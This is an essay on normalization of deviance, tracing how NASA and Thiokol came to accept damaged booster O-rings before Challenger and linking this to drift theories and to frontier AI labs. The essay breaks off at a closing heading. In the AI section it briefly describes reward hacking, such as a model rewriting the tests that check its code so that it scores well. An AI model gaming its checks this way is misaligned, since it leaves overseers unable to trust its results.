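# Normalization of deviance among safety-minded engineers, from the space shuttle to AI labs

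## What is normalization of deviance, and why is it asked about AI labs?

Normalization of deviance is the process by which an organization gradually accepts a known departure from its own safety standard, through repeated decisions that seem reasonable to the people making them. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996, enlarged edition 2015), her study of the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Writers on aviation and computer security have since used the term, and people now ask whether the same process is happening at the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence.

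Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* (2017) gives the everyday example of a driver who checks phone messages at the wheel. Nothing happens, so the driver does it again. After enough uneventful trips, checking becomes a normal part of driving, and the driver may even believe it is safe. The hundredth trip is about as dangerous as the first, but the driver's sense of what counts as dangerous has changed.

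The example is a little misleading, because the driver is alone and probably knows that the law forbids it. Vaughan's engineers worked in a large agency with written rules for nearly everything, and by her account they followed them. Her central claim is that "behaviour that outsiders see as objectively deviant can become normal and acceptable" to insiders, as she told an interviewer in Davies (1996), *Risk in the rules*. The outsiders usually arrive after an accident, and before it the insiders see themselves as conforming.

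Vaughan found that an audit of NASA's paperwork would have found it in order. The hardware deviated first, behaving in ways its design did not allow for (engineers call such behaviour an anomaly). The agency then accepted the anomaly through repeated exceptions, until its working limit was far from the original standard, meaning the limit that held before anyone granted an exception. Popular versions of the idea often leave this out. *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance* (Schneier, 2016) passes on a definition in which people grow used to deviant behaviour although they "far exceed their own rules" for basic safety, which a competent audit would catch.

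### The shuttle and its seals

Two solid rocket boosters, steel cylinders full of propellant, supplied most of the shuttle's thrust at liftoff. The contractor Morton Thiokol made them in segments, which crews stacked at the launch site in Florida. The joints made there were called field joints, to distinguish them from the joints Thiokol closed at the factory. Two rubber O-rings, thin loops running all the way around the booster, sealed each field joint against the hot gas inside. The secondary O-ring was a backup in case the primary failed.

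Before every flight, NASA held a Flight Readiness Review, a series of meetings at four levels in which engineers had to defend their assessment of each known risk. The meetings were open to all and deliberately adversarial.

On the evening before Challenger's last launch, engineers at Thiokol argued that the low temperatures expected the next morning could stop the O-rings in the booster joints from sealing. Managers overruled them. The next day, January 28, 1986, hot gas escaped through one of the joints and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard. NASA had kept flying the shuttle even though O-rings had been coming back damaged for years.

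### From misconduct to mistake

Vaughan at first assumed that misconduct explained the Challenger accident. In 1986 she was writing a book comparing corporate crime, police misconduct and domestic violence, and she wanted to add a complex organization that did not seek profit. NASA seemed perfect because the presidential commission that investigated the accident described schedule pressure, broken rules and managers who kept bad news from their superiors. She planned to give the case a chapter.

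She also started with a theory from her 1983 book, which held that competition and scarcity push organizations to break rules, their structure gives them opportunities to do so, and regulators fail to deter them. Her definition of misconduct required broken rules, so she closely examined the three most controversial violations that the commission had alleged. Vaughan (2004) recounts in *Theorizing disaster* that, in the thirteenth month of the project, she found the alleged violations were "completely in accordance with NASA rules", so she discarded her hypothesis and started over.

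In one of Vaughan's examples, NASA managers placed a launch constraint on the boosters in 1985, after a mission with extensive O-ring damage. The booster project manager waived the constraint before each remaining flight up to Challenger, and nobody fixed the O-rings in the meantime. Members of the commission were furious because they misread both terms, taking a launch constraint for an order not to fly and "waive" for a polite word meaning "ignore". She found that under NASA's procedures, a launch constraint required an extra review before flight. A waiver was the signed document that recorded the outcome of that review and allowed an exception to a rule.

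The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, was similarly astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on the engineering charts for the boosters, and compared NASA's conduct to Russian roulette. But the commission had retrieved only the booster charts. Vaughan found the same words on charts for other parts of the shuttle, and then found an explanation in a document from before the first flight. It said that the shuttle was experimental, that some risk would remain after engineers had done all they could, and that someone had to state before each launch whether that risk was acceptable.

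The discovery undermines the inference from "they waived it" to "they knew and did not care". It does not show that the risk was in fact acceptable, because a signed form can record a bad judgment.

So Vaughan stopped looking for violations and used the records to reconstruct, in order, the whole history of decisions about the boosters from 1977 to 1985. The records included more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents in the National Archives and about 9,000 more pages of transcripts from 160 interviews by government investigators. Nearly 60 percent of the people interviewed never testified before the commission. The commission had three months for its work, compared with Vaughan's nine years, and searched its database by keyword and name. Of the 15 working engineers who took part in the debate on the eve of the launch, it called as witnesses only the seven who had opposed launching.

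The documents written before the accident are better evidence than the interviews, because the people who wrote them did not know it would happen. The interviews took place after seven people had died, and those interviewed were grieving and had reputations to protect. Vaughan told Davies that talk after so public an event would be "distorted by retrospection", so she studied the paperwork for years before doing her own interviews with NASA's staff. She left the five most important managers until 1992. Whether she was still too generous to them is disputed.

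### The three parts of the explanation

Her explanation combines what happened among the engineers with what happened around and above them. She argues that no part is enough without the others.

The process began with decisions in the working group, the managers and engineers closest to the boosters. When a booster came back with a damaged O-ring, they treated the damage as a possible danger, analysed it, and concluded that the risk was acceptable. The first time, they set a numerical limit on acceptable damage. After a safe flight, that limit became a precedent, and they judged the next damaged O-ring by a standard that already allowed some damage. Over repeated launches, the group developed a shared belief that it was safe to fly.

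Vaughan argues in *System Effects* that engineers did not connect the warnings because they did not look like warnings of the same thing. Some were mixed, as when one flight came back damaged, the next came back undamaged, and engineers concluded that they had fixed the problem. Others were weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Later the damage became routine, and engineers took its regularity as a sign that the machine was working as predicted.

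Vaughan argues that the group kept flying while it worked on the seals, instead of stopping to redesign them, because of the culture of production, a set of shared assumptions that made meeting schedule, cost and procedure part of doing the job well. The White House and Congress had cut the shuttle's budget at the outset and made efficiency the measure of its success. NASA's leaders sped up the launch schedule to secure their funding. This seemed normal to the engineers, whose training and earlier jobs had taught them to expect tight budgets and compromise. One booster manager told Vaughan, "On the joints, we were just eroding O-rings." He had spent far more time on the parachutes, because a booster sank if its parachute failed, and that was expensive.

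NASA halted flights for dangers that it recognised as clear, such as a cracked fuel duct to the main engine, and it delayed launches so often that the press mocked it. Schedule pressure affected its decisions about ambiguous problems, the kind that the shuttle seemed able to withstand. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had themselves written the risk assessments that justified the earlier flights, so the pressure did not set cautious engineers against reckless managers, at least until the night before the launch.

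Everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring damage, but nobody else stepped in. Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way division of labour and hierarchy can hide the seriousness of a problem without anyone concealing it. At the lowest level of the Flight Readiness Review, engineers brought thick packages of charts and argued all day. By the top level, the presentation on the boosters was down to two pages and ten minutes, and it left out the doubts and contradictory data. NASA's internal safety staff depended on the agency for money and authority and could not run their own tests. An outside safety panel was independent, but it visited infrequently and heard about a problem only if the engineers had already classed it as serious.

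The rival explanation is amoral calculation, in which managers understood the danger and traded safety for schedule. The commission's report left readers with that impression, and Vaughan at first shared it, understandably, because both explanations include money trouble, production pressure and weak oversight. She remarks that her finished theory of a mistake closely matches, part for part, her old theory of misconduct. The explanations differ in what people believed when they signed. Amoral calculators know that the thing is dangerous, so they would probably conceal it, and replacing them should help. People who have normalized a deviation believe that it is safe, so they tend to leave an orderly paper trail, and their replacements inherit the same pressures and precedents.

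For that reason, Vaughan predicted in 1996 that new people in the same jobs would produce another accident. NASA lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003. This supports her explanation, though perhaps less than it first appears, because a new set of amoral, calculating managers under the same budget might also have lost a shuttle.

### Related ideas about slow failure

Several other researchers have described organizations that slide towards disaster over years. They often call this drift, a cumulative movement away from the original standard that nobody intended in any single decision. The theories overlap, and people tend to use their names interchangeably, but the theories differ on what changes and who can notice it.

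The earliest is Barry Turner's. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), he studied the public inquiries into three major disasters and traced the disasters to rigid institutional beliefs, distracting side issues and neglected complaints from outsiders. He described failures of foresight and an incubation period, during which events at odds with accepted beliefs build up unnoticed, according to the later review *Barry Turner*. People at NASA did notice the damage, and they measured it, wrote it up and signed off on it, which makes the case uncomfortable.

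Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictured work as movement within a bounded space. Managers push to lower costs and workers try to reduce their effort, and together these pressures move work towards the boundary of safe performance. When a plant has several layers of protection, breaching one has no visible effect, so nobody can tell how near the boundary is. Rasmussen's mechanism would operate even if no one ever discussed a safety standard, whereas Vaughan's depends on such discussions.

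In April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. In *Friendly Fire*, Scott Snook, a US Army officer, blames practical drift, the gradual departure of practice from written procedure. *Practical drift and writing safety rules* (Leemann, 2011) explains that each group adapts the rules to its own tasks while assuming that every other group still follows the original ones. Unlike the forces in Iraq, whose practice drifted away from unchanged rules, NASA kept following its rules while the exceptions they permitted gradually changed.

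The broadest of these theories is Sidney Dekker's drift into failure, which builds on the work of Vaughan, Rasmussen and Snook. The main example in Dekker's *Why we need new accident models* is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed off California in 2000 after a screw mechanism in its tail failed for lack of grease. The manufacturer had originally recommended greasing the part every 300 to 350 flight hours. The interval was 700 hours in 1985, 1,000 in 1987, 1,200 in 1991, 1,600 in 1994 and, from 1996, eight months, which for this airline meant about 2,550 hours. Each extension made sense to the people who approved it, and each took the previous interval as its starting point. Mechanics did not have to record the wear they measured, so the organization could not track how it grew. Drift of this sort can happen without a known warning sign, whereas normalization of deviance is narrower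 and applies only where people have noticed a deviation and decided to accept it.

### Why the question arises for AI

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Part of the training works by reward: the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Sometimes the model earns a high score by unintended means instead of doing the task, for instance by rewriting the tests that check its code. Researchers call this reward hacking. Before and after release, the lab runs evaluations, which test what the model can do and how it behaves, and publishes results in a system card, a report that accompanies the model. It also publishes a safety framework, a policy stating which capabilities or risks require which safeguards. As with the shuttle, the builders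 learn much about their system by running it, set their own written limits, hold a review before launch, and face competitors who are not waiting. Many lab staff say they fear the technology they are building, but that may not be enough to protect the labs, because the engineers in Vaughan's study also took danger seriously. Those who objected to the Challenger launch had earlier brought about a two-month delay to another launch, yet between the first damaged O-ring and the last they had agreed, flight after flight, that the risk was acceptable.

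## How did NASA's engineers come to accept damaged O-rings?

NASA and Thiokol learned in 1977 that the booster joint did not work as its designers had expected. As the evidence got worse over the next eight years, they kept finding reasons to fly. The main public record of those decisions is the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the accident, led by former Attorney General William Rogers. Vaughan's account mostly agrees with the report on dates and measurements.

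### A joint that opened instead of closing

At each field joint, the rim of one steel segment fitted into a slot in the next, with two O-rings squeezed between the metal surfaces. Heat-resistant putty lay between the O-rings and the burning propellant. Thiokol expected the pressure at ignition to push the putty towards the O-rings, compress the air in between and force the primary O-ring into the gap it had to seal.

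Thiokol had based the design on the Titan III, an Air Force rocket with an excellent record. The Titan joint had one O-ring, so the shuttle's joint, which had two, looked safer. But the Titan's insulation fitted tightly, and its designers did not intend the O-ring to take the full force of the gas. The shuttle's O-rings had only putty in front of them and had to take that force. The second O-ring also made the joint longer, so it bent more easily.

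In a 1977 test, engineers filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The metal at the joints bent apart by as much as 0.052 inches, although the engineers had expected it to press together. This effect, which they called joint rotation, loosened the squeeze on the O-rings just after ignition, when the rings had to seal.

Thiokol's engineers doubted that joint rotation would cause much trouble and scheduled no tests of it. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, were far more worried. In October 1977 Leon Ray of Marshall called the option of "no change" to the design unacceptable and recommended altering the metal parts. Ray also drafted two memos that his branch chief, John Miller, signed and sent to a superior in 1978 and 1979. They warned of hot gas leaks and catastrophic failure, and objected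 that the joint used its O-rings in a way that violated industry and government practice. An O-ring manufacturer told Ray that the joint's gap was larger than any in its experience. The commission found no reply to either memo.

Ray's objection led to a remedy, though a smaller one than the redesign he thought best. The commission saw this as a case of managers ignoring their engineers, but Vaughan points out that Ray's 1977 report listed several changes that would make the design acceptable, and that he later joined the team that carried them out. By 1980 the joint had larger O-rings and thicker shims (metal strips that tightened the fit), and NASA's specialists judged its safety margins adequate.

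### One seal instead of two

NASA rated critical parts of the shuttle by what would happen if they failed. A part rated Criticality 1 could destroy the shuttle by failing on its own. Criticality 1R, with R for redundant, meant that a backup would have to fail too. NASA rated the joint 1R in November 1980, but noted in writing that nobody knew whether the secondary O-ring would seal if the primary failed after pressure passed about 40 percent of its maximum.

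Further tests in 1982 persuaded Marshall's managers that they could not count on the secondary O-ring once the joint had rotated, and on December 17 they removed the R, for "redundant", from the joint's 1R criticality rating. The joint now broke a rule. Under the shuttle's 1977 requirements, a system of this kind had to be at least "fail-safe", meaning it could suffer one failure and still bring the mission to a successful end. NASA headquarters waived the requirement on March 28, 1983, a week before the next launch. Two shuttle managers told the commission's interviewers that NASA approved the waiver so that this flight could go ahead. Michael Weeks, who signed it, denied that the waiver was connected to the launch.

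The managers pointed out that the Titan had flown with a single O-ring and that the shuttle's joint had held in test firings. They also believed that the secondary O-ring would still work in the first moments after ignition, and that it would fail later only if small variations in the size of the parts added up badly. So they still believed that, nearly all the time, the joint had two seals. Weeks remembered the booster as "probably one of the least worrisome things we had in the program". Some documents at Thiokol and Marshall still listed the joint as 1R long after the change.

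### How much erosion was too much?

In November 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary O-ring that was a little over a quarter of an inch thick. No primary O-ring in a recovered field joint ever showed deeper erosion. The original standard allowed no erosion, because neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings.

Thiokol blamed the damage on small holes in the putty, through which a jet of hot gas could strike one spot on the O-ring. Its engineers calculated that such a jet could remove at most 0.090 inches. In the laboratory, an O-ring with 0.095 inches cut away still sealed at about three times a motor's normal pressure. The engineers therefore had an explanation for the damage, a limit on its size, and a test suggesting that an O-ring could survive it, although the cut in the test exceeded that limit by only 0.005 inches.

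Vaughan (1997) writes in *Targets for Firefighting Safety* that the critical decision was to keep flying after this first damage. One manager told her that accepting the first anomaly was like losing your virginity: "You can't go back." Yet the commission found that the damage did not come up at any level of the Flight Readiness Review for the next flight, and Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system.

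O-rings eroded again in February 1984, in a field joint and a nozzle joint, where the booster's case meets its nozzle. This time Thiokol filed a report, and the figures of 0.090 and 0.095 inches became the official grounds for continuing to fly. Marshall recorded that the problem needed no remedial action. On March 30, the top level of the review approved the next flight, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion".

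Several engineers were unhappy with this. George Morefield, who worked for another booster contractor, warned that if a jet burned through the primary O-ring, it would damage the secondary in the same way. Keith Coates at Marshall called Thiokol's plans for resolving the problem "very weak". Headquarters asked for a formal review of the joints. Thiokol sent a plan in May, but the final response took another 15 months.

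Part of the increase in erosion came from a safety test. Before each flight, crews pumped air into the space between the two O-rings to check that they sealed. At low pressure the putty could hold the air in by itself, so a joint with a bad O-ring could pass. NASA therefore raised the pressure in stages from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch, enough to blow through the putty. This made the test more reliable, but it also left holes in the putty that hot gas could pass through at ignition.

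Only one of the first nine flights had damage in a field joint. After January 1984, when engineers began testing the field joints at the highest pressure, more than half of flights did. In the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12 percent to 56 percent and then 88 percent as the test pressure increased. Engineers on both sides knew that higher test pressure was connected to more damage. They preferred a properly tested seal with some erosion to one that might never have worked. That choice was defensible, but it meant that they now expected a correctly performed check to cause some damage.

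### Hot gas gets past the seal

The shuttle launched on January 24, 1985, after three nights of about 20°F in Florida. The O-rings were at 53°F at launch, the coldest yet. In two field joints, hot gas got past the primary O-ring before it sealed, which engineers call blow-by. In one of those joints, the gas reached the secondary O-ring and left signs of heat. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, inspected the joints and found the grease between the O-rings black "just like coal".

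Blow-by was a different danger from the gas jets on earlier flights. A jet can erode only a limited amount of an O-ring that has already sealed. In blow-by, gas flows around an O-ring that has not yet sealed and erodes it much faster. Boisjoly described this as a race between sealing and eroding. The calculated maximum erosion of 0.090 inches applied only to an O-ring that sealed.

Two weeks later Thiokol gave Marshall its most detailed analysis so far, which named cold as a factor for the first time. Thiokol concluded that the next flight might show the same behaviour and that this was "not desirable but is acceptable". When the matter reached the top level of the review on February 21, the 18 pages of analysis had become a one-page chart with no mention of temperature. The chart described damage to the O-rings as an "acceptable risk because of limited exposure and redundancy" and cited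 the March 1984 review.

That reference is perhaps the clearest evidence of how the standard moved, because it used a decision about ordinary erosion to justify accepting blow-by. The word "redundancy" also shows the change, since NASA had officially stopped relying on redundancy in 1982. Glynn Lunney, a manager who had handled the resulting waiver, told the commission that he could not rely on the secondary O-ring but had expected the primary always to be there. By 1985, Thiokol was justifying damage to the primary partly by assuming that the secondary would work.

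On June 25, 1985, Thiokol's engineers took apart a nozzle joint that had flown in April. The primary O-ring had never sealed, and gas had eroded it by 0.171 inches. That was nearly twice the supposed maximum, and more than twice the 0.070 inches that a newer model predicted. The secondary O-ring had held, but gas had eroded it by 0.032 inches, which had never happened to a secondary O-ring before.

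The engineers concluded that the failed O-ring could never have sealed, and that putty had hidden the fault when the joint passed its leak check at 100 pounds per square inch. All later nozzle joints would be checked at 200 pounds. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint and then waived it for each flight. On July 2, officials at the top level of the review heard about the failure and the fix, but not about how far the erosion had exceeded the prediction.

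Sally Ride, an astronaut who sat on the commission, asked Mulloy why he had not put a constraint on the field joints as well, since the nozzle joint had just proved the erosion analysis wrong. He blamed the nozzle joint's weaker leak check and said the field joints already had the stronger one. This was a reasonable engineering answer, but it also let the group keep using its old analysis for the kind of joint whose failure later destroyed Challenger. When another commissioner suggested that NASA had raised its criteria for flight as the damage got worse, Mulloy asked if he meant the failed primary seal, and then agreed.

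### Worried engineers and a closed file

By the summer of 1985, some of Thiokol's engineers were frightened. On July 31, Boisjoly wrote to his vice president that if a field joint failed the way the nozzle joint had, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, and the result could be a catastrophe. Vaughan argues that the word "catastrophe" would not have alarmed NASA's managers, because it was an official category of failure and more than 700 shuttle parts had the same rating as the boosters. She may be right about the word, but Boisjoly also wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, which is hard to read as routine bureaucratic language.

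On August 19, managers from Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on every instance of erosion so far. They called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint "most critical" but advised that "it is safe to continue flying existing design" with a 200-pound leak check and clean, well-fitted joints. The commission thought the erosion history alone should have led headquarters to demand a fix before the next flight.

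Thiokol set up a task force to fix the field joint and drew up 43 possible designs, but the work went slowly. In October Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, opened a report with the word "HELP!" and complained that others in the company were delaying the task force by every possible means. He told task force members that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had solved the problem. When the commission asked if he had voiced this concern, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

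In December 1985, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the erosion problem in the tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. A Marshall director wanted old items off the list. Asked why he had proposed closing a problem he was still trying to solve, Thiokol's Brian Russell said, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he rejected the request, but that the staff who ran the system marked the problem closed anyway, on January 23, 1986. Challenger's readiness review therefore had no open item on the joint.

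### The five-step cycle

Vaughan found the same five steps in the records of one launch after another. Engineers saw a signal of potential danger, officially acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence, and officially accepted the risk, and then the shuttle flew.

In February 1984, for example, the signal was an eroded field joint, which Thiokol acknowledged in a problem report. The review compared the calculated maximum erosion of 0.090 inches with the 0.095 inches that an O-ring had survived in the laboratory. Headquarters accepted the risk on March 30, and the shuttle flew on April 6. The next year, after the cold January flight, Mulloy sent an urgent message asking for a summary of all the erosion to date. Thiokol judged the new damage consistent with the existing data, headquarters accepted it, and the shuttle flew again in April.

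At the review, NASA judged new damage against past damage. Mulloy told the commission that addressing a launch constraint meant checking whether the latest observation was "within our experience base". But that experience base grew with every damaged O-ring that came back from a flight, and nobody was still comparing the damage with a standard of no damage.

| Date | What engineers learned | Standard it broke | What NASA then accepted |
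|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | The joint opens under pressure | The joint should close | An opening joint, with larger O-rings and thicker shims |
| November 1981 | 0.053 inches of erosion on a primary O-ring | Hot gas should not touch the O-rings | Further flights while Thiokol studied the putty |
| December 1982 | The secondary O-ring may not seal | Systems must survive one failure | One dependable seal, by waiver |
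| February 1984 | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Hot gas should not touch the O-rings | Erosion up to 0.090 inches |
| January 1985 | Hot gas passes two primary O-rings in field joints | The primary should seal before gas gets by | Brief blow-by, with the secondary as backup |
| April 1985 flight | A nozzle primary never seals and the secondary erodes | Erosion should not exceed 0.090 inches | Flight by flight, with a stronger leak check |
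| January 27, 1986 | Forecast far below the coldest launch so far | No earlier flight below 53°F | Launch with the joint at 31°F |

The pattern fits some rows better than others. Most of the official steps are missing after the 1981 damage. The damage in the summer of 1985 was well beyond anything NASA had accepted, so precedent could not have justified it, and the engineers relied on a new explanation.

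Eventually the booster project stopped treating erosion as an anomaly. NASA required each project to log its anomalies and have them formally closed before the next flight. When Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, reviewed the reports after the accident, he found that the project had not been logging erosion, so no report about it passed from one flight to the next.

### Mixed, weak and routine signals

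The pattern is obvious in the full list, but the engineers saw the damage one flight at a time, as the mixed, weak and routine signals that Vaughan describes. Mixed signals could have trivial causes, since a piece of lint was enough to damage an O-ring. In 1984, three flights with heat damage or erosion were followed by two undamaged flights in October and November.

Vaughan's example of a weak signal is the cold flight of January 1985. Engineers suspected that the cold had damaged the O-rings, but other things had also caused damage, and they did not expect three such cold nights again. Boisjoly recalled that there was "no scramble to get temperature data".

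However, Thiokol did run some bench tests that spring. Engineers squeezed an O-ring between metal plates, moved the plates apart as the joint would, and timed how long the rubber took to regain contact. At 100°F it never lost contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when they stopped the test. In flight, the O-ring had a fraction of a second to do so. Thiokol sent these results to Marshall in August, but did not mention temperature when it briefed Marshall on erosion in September. The omission suggests that Vaughan is right about how weak the signal seemed then, even though the figures now look alarming.

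By mid-1985, O-ring damage had become routine. Almost every flight came back with some, though one in October had none. The engineers had predicted that the stronger leak check would cause more erosion, and when it did, they concluded that they understood the joint.

### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of January 27, 1986, Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard that the temperature at the launch site could fall to 18°F overnight. Allan McDonald, who represented the company in Florida, asked them to recommend a launch temperature and told them that this should be an engineering decision, not a management one. In a call at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol suggested delaying the launch until noon or later the next day. A longer teleconference, with 34 participants by Vaughan's count, began at 8:45 p.m. and linked Thiokol in Utah, Marshall in Alabama and the Kennedy Space Center in Florida.

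The engineers had prepared in a rush because they wanted a decision before the ground crew began fuelling the shuttle after midnight. Draining the tank again was slow and expensive. They divided the charts among themselves and faxed each one as they finished it, so nobody checked the whole set for consistency. They also reused some charts from earlier presentations in which the same data had supported flying.

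Boisjoly argued mainly that cold would make the primary O-ring seal more slowly, because cold rubber is harder and cold grease is thicker. He compared sealing with cold rubber to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. While the O-ring moved into place, the joint would be opening. If the primary failed within roughly the first 170 milliseconds, the secondary could still take over. After that, the secondary's chances of sealing fell quickly, and a slow primary might not fail until it was too late. As evidence that cold mattered, he described the black grease from the January 1985 flight, which extended around an arc of 80 degrees on one joint and 110 degrees on another.

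NASA's managers asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern. He said he could not, and that he knew only that the conditions were "away from goodness in the current data base". Someone on the line pointed out that soot had also got past an O-ring on a flight in October, at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had been much worse. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then presented the recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

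Mulloy rejected the reasoning. He argued that NASA had known since 1982 that it might be flying with one effective seal, and that nothing in the charts changed the case for doing so. He also thought Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it, and he said something to the effect that it might keep the shuttle on the ground until April. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of engineering, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, at first stood by his engineers, but then asked for five minutes to talk in private.

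The private discussion in Utah lasted about half an hour. Jerry Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager there, opened it by saying they needed to make a management decision. An engineer named Arnold Thompson walked to the managers' end of the table and sketched the joint for them again, but stopped when he saw he was not getting through. Boisjoly tried again with photographs of the soot, and gave up too. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers then agreed to launch.

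Kilminster came back on the line and read out the new recommendation. He said that the temperature was a concern but the data were inconclusive, that the O-ring could survive three times the worst erosion so far, and that the secondary would seal if the primary did not. A Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Vaughan found that people at the other two sites had expected Thiokol to recommend against launching. While Thiokol was off the line, the top decision maker at Marshall was listing the people to call to stop the launch. Those listening in Alabama and Florida did not learn that engineers in Utah still objected, and the engineers did not know they had support elsewhere.

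### Who had to prove what

Lund later tried to explain to the Presidential Commission why he had changed his mind. In all his earlier dealings with Marshall, he said, Thiokol had to defend its claim that the boosters were ready to fly, but that night "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He and his colleagues looked for a way to prove that the motor would fail and could not find one. Lund noticed the reversal only days later, but Boisjoly had felt it during the meeting. Boisjoly quoted a colleague who said that the engineers had to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that launching was unsafe.

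No evidence could have met that demand, as Feynman pointed out when he questioned Boisjoly. Five of Challenger's six field joints held, so a proof that the cold would make the seals fail would have been wrong about five of them. At most, the engineers could have shown that failure was more likely in the cold. McDonald similarly told the commission that the data were not conclusive, but that some things were going in the wrong direction and the conditions were far outside their experience.

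Vaughan attributes the reversal to NASA's usual rules for engineering arguments rather than to a trick by its managers. NASA had always required engineers to support a recommendation with quantitative analysis, and had always let others attack it. Hunches and observations were acceptable in the laboratory but not in a launch decision. For years Thiokol's engineers had recommended launching, so they had to give numbers showing that it was safe. That night, for the first time on the eve of a launch, they recommended against it. Everyone applied the same rule, so the engineers now had to give numbers showing that launching was dangerous. Hardy testified that the discussion resembled many earlier ones about readiness. Vaughan thinks that engineers' concern should have been enough to stop a launch, even without the kind of analysis needed to approve one.

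Boisjoly's argument was weak by the standards of the meeting. It depended mainly on the appearance and extent of the soot in two joints, and a warm flight was a counterexample. Nobody had plotted damage against temperature for all the flights, including the undamaged ones. Boisjoly had measurements from bench tests, but he could not use them to determine the temperature at which a joint would fail. He had been trying since October to get more. Thiokol's charts even included data suggesting that an O-ring would work at 30°F.

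The managers had firmer numbers than Boisjoly, but these did not fully address his worry about how quickly a cold O-ring would move. An O-ring with 0.125 inches cut away had still sealed, which showed how much damage an O-ring could survive. Mulloy also had two tests at 30°F that addressed speed, but they used a test device instead of an actual joint.

The 53°F limit also weakened the engineers' case. It was the temperature of the coldest earlier flight, whose damage Thiokol had called acceptable a year before. They had set the limit at the last accepted exception, as reviewers had done with erosion, so they had no independent reason why 53°F was safe and 50°F was not. Lund said he worried that nobody knew how much colder they could go. The limit also ruled out the easy compromise of waiting a few hours, because the afternoon forecast was between 40 and 50°F.

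McDonald thought the motor's qualified temperature range was a better limit to enforce. As he understood it, Thiokol had qualified the motor only for 40 to 90°F. He testified that he could see why NASA objected to 53°F, but not how it could accept a recommendation to launch below 40. He argued this with Mulloy in Florida while the managers in Utah were off the line, and the engineers there could not hear him. Mulloy answered that the limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald called this asinine, since that much propellant would stay warm for hours in any cold. His argument was the closest anyone came that night to invoking an original standard.

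Mulloy did not tell Aldrich about the dispute when they spoke later that night. He considered it a matter for his own level and thought it was already settled. He testified that launching required no waiver because NASA had never set a temperature limit for the joint.

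## Was the Challenger launch an honest mistake?

Vaughan concluded that the launch was an honest mistake. She argues that the people who launched Challenger were wrong about the danger but were sincere and kept to NASA's rules. Her critics reply that engineers gave a clear warning and managers with more authority overruled it. Her account fits the records well for the years before the launch, but less well for the night before it.

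### The Rogers Commission's explanation

The Presidential Commission called the launch decision flawed and put much of the blame on poor communication. Jesse Moore, who was in charge of space flight at NASA headquarters, and Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, were at the top of the launch decision chain. Neither knew that Thiokol had first advised against launching, or that its engineers still objected. Nor did they know about the launch constraint on the boosters, or that it had been waived six times in a row. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

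It also found that Marshall's managers tended to keep serious problems to themselves, and that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference. Its harshest finding was that Thiokol's managers reversed their recommendation at Marshall's urging and against their engineers' views "in order to accommodate a major customer".

Vaughan reads the Commission's report as portraying managers who knowingly took a chance to stay on schedule. She thinks the Commission got this impression by mistaking ordinary NASA procedures, such as waivers, for recklessness. She uses her own theory to explain the Commission's errors. By her account, the Commission had a tight deadline, so it hired investigators to do most of the interviews and relied on their briefings, which lost detail and context much as the Flight Readiness Review did. The investigators also knew the launch had ended in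 disaster, so they looked for the bad decisions that led to it and suggested witnesses who could explain them.

But the Commission's report is less one-sided than this suggests. It said that neither Thiokol's managers nor Marshall's project managers appeared to believe that O-ring damage was a critical risk. They thought there was "ample margin to fly with O-ring erosion" as long as the joint passed its leak check at the highest pressure. Elsewhere the report said that managers at first did not see that the joint was dangerous, then did not fix it, and finally accepted the risk of flying with it, which is roughly the sequence Vaughan describes. The main disagreement is about the engineers. The Commission thought NASA had rejected their judgment, but Vaughan found that they had written the risk assessments themselves, and the paperwork supports her account.

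Her claim that nobody broke the rules is probably a little too strong. Aldrich testified about a problem that was not among the alleged violations she checked. In the summer of 1985, Marshall and NASA headquarters had reviewed the O-rings without going through his office, which he thought was "against the documented reporting channels". This is weak evidence of misconduct, since Marshall was telling headquarters about the damage, but it meant that Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, did not hear about it.

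Vaughan accepts that there was schedule pressure, and quotes an engineer who said that nobody has to tell you the schedule is important "when you see people working evenings and weekends round the clock". But she denies that the pressure made people accept a danger they recognised. NASA had already delayed Challenger three times and the flight before it seven times, which it would not have done if it put the schedule above everything. The delays do not settle the matter, though, because it is much easier to hold up a launch for a hazard anyone can measure than for a disputed theory about cold rubber. NASA called off the launch planned for January 27, for example, because of high crosswinds.

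### Who believed the launch was safe?

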